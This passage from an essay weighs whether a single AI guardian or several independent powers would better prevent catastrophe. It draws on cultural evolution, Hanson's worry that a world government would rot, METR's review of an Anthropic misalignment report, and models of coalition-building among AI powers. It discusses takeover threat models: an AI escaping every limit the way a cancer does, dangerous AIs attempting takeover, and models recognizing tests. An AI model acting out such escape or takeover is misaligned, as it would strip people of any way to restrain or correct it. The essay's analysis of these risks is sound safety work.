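Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024), in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene*, describe a similar difficulty, which they call the population structure problem. Their subject is the environment, and they ask whether humanity is likely to evolve the laws and institutions it needs to look after a planet. They count these as traits of a group, along with such things as irrigation systems and fishing quotas. The argument rests on four observations:

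1. In the very long run, competition among groups drives human cultural evolution, and this requires many groups.
2. Looking after a planet requires traits on the scale of a planet, such as laws that bind every country. Selection could produce them if there were many planet-sized societies.
3. Societies usually learn to manage a resource only after they have grown large enough to control it. Fines for pollution, for example, are stronger within countries than between them.
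4. Selection among groups that share a planet favors traits that help each group take resources before the others do.

If each society controlled its own planet, good planetary management could evolve, because the societies that managed their planets well would outlast the rest. But all societies share one planet. As Waring and colleagues write, "we have only one patch", and competition among the societies on it works against managing it well.

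Whaling is an example of management lagging behind exploitation. People built ships that could hunt whales across oceans, and countries agreed to limit the catch only after whale numbers had fallen. A guardian could not wait that long, because its main task would be to prevent disasters that would leave no survivors to learn from them.

In the Nautilus interview *Evolution Led Humans into a Trap* (2024), Waring contrasted the planet with canal irrigation, which improved over a long period as groups copied each other's successes and avoided each other's failures. Humans can't learn to manage Earth's atmosphere this way because they have no society on another planet, such as Mars, whose mistakes they could study.

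Some recent versions of the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that life keeps the Earth habitable, suggest that a single planet could improve by trying different arrangements in turn. On this view, arrangements that upset the environment collapse, others replace them, and stable ones accumulate simply because they last. Waring and colleagues doubt that this could work for human societies, because the whole planet reorganizes very slowly while the groups on it evolve quickly in the opposite direction. It would work even less well for guardians, because a civilization whose guardian failed might not survive to try another.

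A guardian that stopped countries from racing each other for resources would solve part of the problem, because competition among them would no longer work against planetary management. Waring and colleagues fear that this race will otherwise favor more aggressive societies with more destructive weapons, a fear much like the one that leads people to want a guardian. But there would still be no other planets competing with Earth, so selection could not test whether the guardian was a good one.

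Waring and colleagues call their theory new and untested, and their evidence for it is limited. They show that richer countries and larger companies emit more carbon, and infer that selection favors high emissions. The correlation could also arise because wealth lets people use more energy, whether or not high emitters replace others.

They also estimate that there are 300 million companies, which last less than 20 years each, and about 200 countries, which last around 250. At that rate, less than one country ends each year. Selection among states must already be slow, so most improvements in government probably come from planning and copying other states. A guardian could still plan, but it would have no other guardian to copy.

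Waring and colleagues also see foresight as a possible way out. Existing models of how groups learn to manage resources omit it, so people may do better than the models predict. Countries have already agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and on the Paris Agreement on climate change. Such treaties require much less cooperation than a complete major transition would. Waring and colleagues also suggest using peaceful competition, as markets and research grants do, to find better ways for countries to cooperate. They still expect that people will have to build global institutions against the pressure of cultural selection. However, neither treaty needed a world authority, so their success supports doing without a guardian as much as it supports trusting one.

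### Decay from within

A world authority that worked well at first might work less well over time. The economist Robin Hanson raised this possibility in *Will World Government Rot*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He observes that large computer programs tend to rot. Each change to meet a new need ties together parts that were separate, until every further change becomes difficult. Programmers can tidy up the structure for a while, but they nearly always end up starting from scratch. Legal systems grow tangled in a similar way, older companies grow more slowly, and empires rise and fall.

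By contrast, industries with many companies keep improving because newer companies can overtake those that decay. Hanson asks whether global governance is more like such an industry or like a single company. He suspects that without outside competition, officials would be freer to fight over the spoils and suppress dissent. Some of this risk may exist even without a world government, since national officials already hesitate to depart from an international consensus on matters such as medicine, finance and nuclear power.

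Historical states provide partial support. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) found in *The vulnerability of aging states* that a state's risk of ending rose during its first 200 years and then leveled off, with some states lasting for millennia. The data covered 324 premodern states, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, in which the archaeologist Tim Kohler says that droughts and other shocks are often "just triggers" whose effect depends on a society's internal condition.

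The leveling off might mean that old states stop decaying, or just that the fragile ones are already gone. A guardian could be one of the durable ones, but its subjects couldn't know this beforehand. Premodern states also generally had neighbors, so their history is weak evidence of how a state without neighbors would age.

Unlike any empire, an AI guardian could keep an untouched copy of its original program and restore it whenever the current version became corrupt. But programs degrade largely because people keep adapting them to new conditions, so restoring the original would also discard those adaptations. Hanson asks, but doesn't answer, whether it would be enough to keep global systems simple, with few connections between their parts. A guardian that only prevented the use of catastrophic weapons would be simpler than one that also ran an economy, though it would still need updates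 as weapons changed.

Hanson later worried about the opposite problem. He advocates futarchy, a system in which people choose goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, also on Overcoming Bias, he imagines a world futarchy whose goal is to preserve itself for as long as possible while pleasing its residents. It might block every rival while the population shrank comfortably toward extinction, whereas a rotting world government would at least give its opponents a chance to replace it.

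### Losing only once

Natural selection has not eliminated cancer, but animals survive as a group because a tumor normally dies with its host. Suppose all animals had merged into one organism. It might have an excellent immune system, and it would waste no energy fighting or fleeing other animals. But one tumor that got past its defenses would end animal life. In the same way, anyone who subverted a guardian would take its place, with no rivals left to resist.

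Closer cooperation can also expose groups to each other's dangers. *What Got Us Here Won't Get Us There*, an essay on the obstacles to global cooperation, warns that in a fully united humanity, whatever threatens one group will threaten them all. The essay considers whether society could split into separate groups when danger increased and merge again afterward, much as some ant colonies might raise extra queens. It acknowledges that this sounds like science fiction and proposes the more modest rule that as groups merge, people should preserve their ability to separate again.

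A guardian could follow that rule by keeping diversity inside its territory, as Bostrom suggests. Regions might grow different crops, use different software and keep their own laws and reserves. This would help against a crop disease or a computer virus, but much less against a mistake by the guardian itself, since it would govern every region and they could separate only if it let them.

Some division would probably appear even if the guardian didn't want it. The essay points out that families, friendships and natural leaders keep producing smaller groups inside any larger one. Preventing this completely would mean abolishing individuals, at which point "doom-prevention is starting to look more like doom than it should". A guardian would therefore have to tolerate many groups and decide which were dangerous.

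Supporters of a guardian can answer that a world of separate powers could also destroy itself. A commenter on Overcoming Bias compares national armies to a gun in the house of someone at risk of suicide, and argues that world government is a necessary step toward preventing mass death through war. Separate bodies protect a species only if what kills one does not kill the others, and a nuclear war or an engineered disease might kill them all.

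### Could the guardian be the cancer?

A cancer cell escapes the limits that hold its neighbors back and grows at their expense. An AI able to overrule every government would also have escaped the limits that apply to everyone else. Bodies guard against runaway cells by relying on many ordinary cells, each with its own controls, rather than on one cell strong enough to rule the rest.

This comparison is unfair in one respect, because power alone does not make a cell cancerous. A T cell can kill other cells and still serve the body. A guardian that took little for itself and only prevented wars would resemble a T cell more than a tumor. But regulatory cells restrain the body's T cells, and if they fail, only one body dies. If people built the wrong kind of guardian, nothing would be left to restrain it.

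Human tyrannies have usually faced some limit of this kind. The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2005) that a totalitarian state can last only if it finds successors who still believe in it. As long as freer countries exist, the state must either let potential leaders learn from those countries, which undermines their faith in the system, or fall behind. Caplan concluded that the main political and technological dangers are, respectively, movement toward world government and anything that solves the succession problem. An AI guardian could bring both, since it would have no rivals and might never need a successor.

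People under a world government would also have nowhere else to go. The Cato Institute's *cosmopolitan case against world government*, which supports globalization, argues that people can escape a bad national policy by moving abroad but could not "vote with their feet" against a global one. A guardian that let its regions govern themselves would preserve some of this freedom, but people still could not escape the guardian's own rules by moving.

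### What designers could do that selection cannot

The best reply to these objections is that people would design a guardian rather than leave it to evolve. Natural selection cannot adapt organisms to a danger that has not happened yet, and it does not protect them from harm that comes too late in life to affect reproduction. Designers can do better on both counts. They could borrow methods of policing from bodies and states, test them in simulations and compare every copy of the guardian with the original before running the copy.

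But designers also learn largely from failure. Engineers made aircraft safe by investigating crashes and using what they learned to improve other aircraft. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), Beren Millidge writes that a singleton's makers would have to align it correctly on the first attempt, whereas with many AI systems people could learn from a badly aligned one and do better with the next. He doubts that researchers in 2015 could have aligned GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, without having seen it or its predecessors. The methods that work reasonably well today came from several years of trial and error.

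A guardian's designers could practice on weaker systems in the same way, but would not know how far the lessons carried over. The evidence from current systems is not reassuring. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's AI models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning aims that differ from the intended ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

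The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have blocked its publication but did not remove anything. The company also lists several weaknesses in its own case, including that models' abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as the models get larger, or that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

A guardian would have to be more capable than anyone it might need to stop, so its designers could not rely on limited ability to make it safe. They would need the kind of confidence in its goals that METR did not find in Anthropic's report.

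### When is one guardian safer than five societies?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that five independent societies each have a 20 percent chance of ruin over the next century. If ruin stays local, the probability that all five fail is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent. If any one failure destroys everyone, people survive only if all five avoid ruin. The probability of that is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so the risk that everyone is destroyed is about 67 percent.

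Compare these with a guardian that has a 1 percent chance of failing and taking everyone with it. The guardian is about 30 times as dangerous as the five societies if ruin stays local, and 67 times safer if it always spreads. Most real disasters would fall somewhere in between. If a fraction *q* of failures destroys everyone, the chance of losing all five societies is roughly

1 − (1 − 0.2*q*)⁵

with a tiny addition for the chance that they all fail separately.

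| Failures that destroy everyone | Chance of losing all five societies |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.0% |
| 1 in 10 | 9.6% |
| Half | 41% |
| All | 67% |

A guardian with a 1 percent risk is therefore safer if more than about one failure in 100 would spread to everyone. That seems quite likely in a world with engineered diseases. But nobody knows what a guardian's risk would be. A guardian with a 10 percent risk would be safer only if more than about one failure in ten spread, and one with a 50 percent risk only if nearly two-thirds did.

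The 0.03 percent figure also holds only if the societies fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose each still has a 20 percent risk, but 5 percentage points of it come from a cause they all share, such as a flaw in software that everyone uses. The chance of losing all five then rises from 0.03 to about 5 percent, even if no failure spreads from one society to another. If the five always failed together, the chance would be 20 percent. Separate societies give much less protection when they depend on the same technology. A guardian might reduce some shared risks, but the societies would then also share the risk that the guardian itself fails.

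The comparison also changes over time. Suppose that ruin stays local, that the risks recur every century, and that survivors resettle any ruined society before the next century begins. Over 10,000 years, there is a 3 percent chance that all five societies fail in the same century, and a 63 percent chance that a guardian with a risk of 1 percent per century fails. But if all the guardian's risk came at the start, when its designers might get its goals wrong, the total would stay at 1 percent and the guardian would be safer than the five societies. Hanson's worry about rot suggests that the risk would recur or even grow. Bostrom hopes that better checks could bring it close to zero.

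These figures count only total loss. On average, one of the five societies is ruined each century. If the societies are of equal size, that is a fifth of the world's people, compared with an average loss of 1 percent under the guardian. Someone who cared mainly about people alive today might therefore prefer the guardian even if ruin never spread from one society to another, while someone who cared mainly about the long-term survival of civilization would prefer the five societies.

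### Policing among several powers

Several powers could also police each other without a guardian. The parliament of genes works this way. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found many human examples in shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade people to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined anyone who broke it and kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to enforce it.

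Ostrom described systems with many independent centers of decision-making as polycentric. She argued that cities, regions and countries could begin to act on climate change without waiting for one global agreement. If one of them chose a bad policy, the others could learn from the mistake.

Waring and colleagues see some hope in Ostrom's work, but they point out that in models of how such arrangements evolve, a group has to control the resource it manages, so that it benefits from its own restraint. Törbel's villagers had this control because they could keep outsiders' cows off their pasture, but no country can keep its neighbors' carbon dioxide out of its air. Similarly, a country that bans research on dangerous viruses still suffers if another country lets one escape.

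Millidge describes how powerful AI systems might contain each other through coalitions. His model comes from strategy games in which a bigger empire grows faster. A player with an early lead usually beats simple computer opponents, but human opponents anticipate this and combine against the leader. Suppose one power has 30 units of strength and five others have 14 each. The leader can defeat any one of them but not three together. But if the leader grows by 20 percent a year and the others by 10 percent, it will be stronger than all five combined after about ten years, so they have to act before then.

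Millidge thinks rivals would probably have enough time to catch up. Training a new AI model takes three to six months, so a company with a lead of a few months could complete only one or two rounds of improvement before it lost that lead. He considers this weak evidence, because an AI might find a way to improve without retraining.

Millidge acknowledges that real coalitions also form less easily than those in games. Governments in the past could not communicate instantly, and they wanted things besides power. It took European states seven coalitions and more than twenty years of war to defeat revolutionary and Napoleonic France. In Millidge's games, the players often end up in two evenly matched alliances that fight each other forever.

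The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be made safe, uses the same idea to prevent a singleton from forming. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) proposes an international agreement modeled on defensive military alliances and gives historical examples of former enemies that united against an urgent threat. Such an alliance depends on its members agreeing in time that they face a threat.

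Coalitions need roughly equal power, and Millidge adds two other conditions in his December 2025 talk on merging minds, *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*. Agents must remember how others behaved and be able to gain from trade. AI systems might have better memories than people, but those with completely opposed goals could not gain from trading with each other.

Several powers may also be unable to stop a determined attacker. A majority can contain one dangerous AI, much as societies contain criminals, if defending is as easy as attacking, but punishment comes too late if attacking is much easier. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, which favors a world of several powers, lists the spread of biological and cyber weapons and repeated takeover attempts among that world's main dangers. Millidge adds that defenses against takeover would protect dangerous AIs as well as people, because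 a well-aligned AI could not easily remove its dangerous rivals either.

Bostrom's worry about competition also applies to coalitions. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* raises the possibility that coalitions that spend resources on safety, beauty and human welfare will lose ground to those that do not. AI systems could also drift from their original goals as they learn from each other. The powers in a stable balance would police threats to themselves, but they would protect humans only if enough of them still had a reason to.
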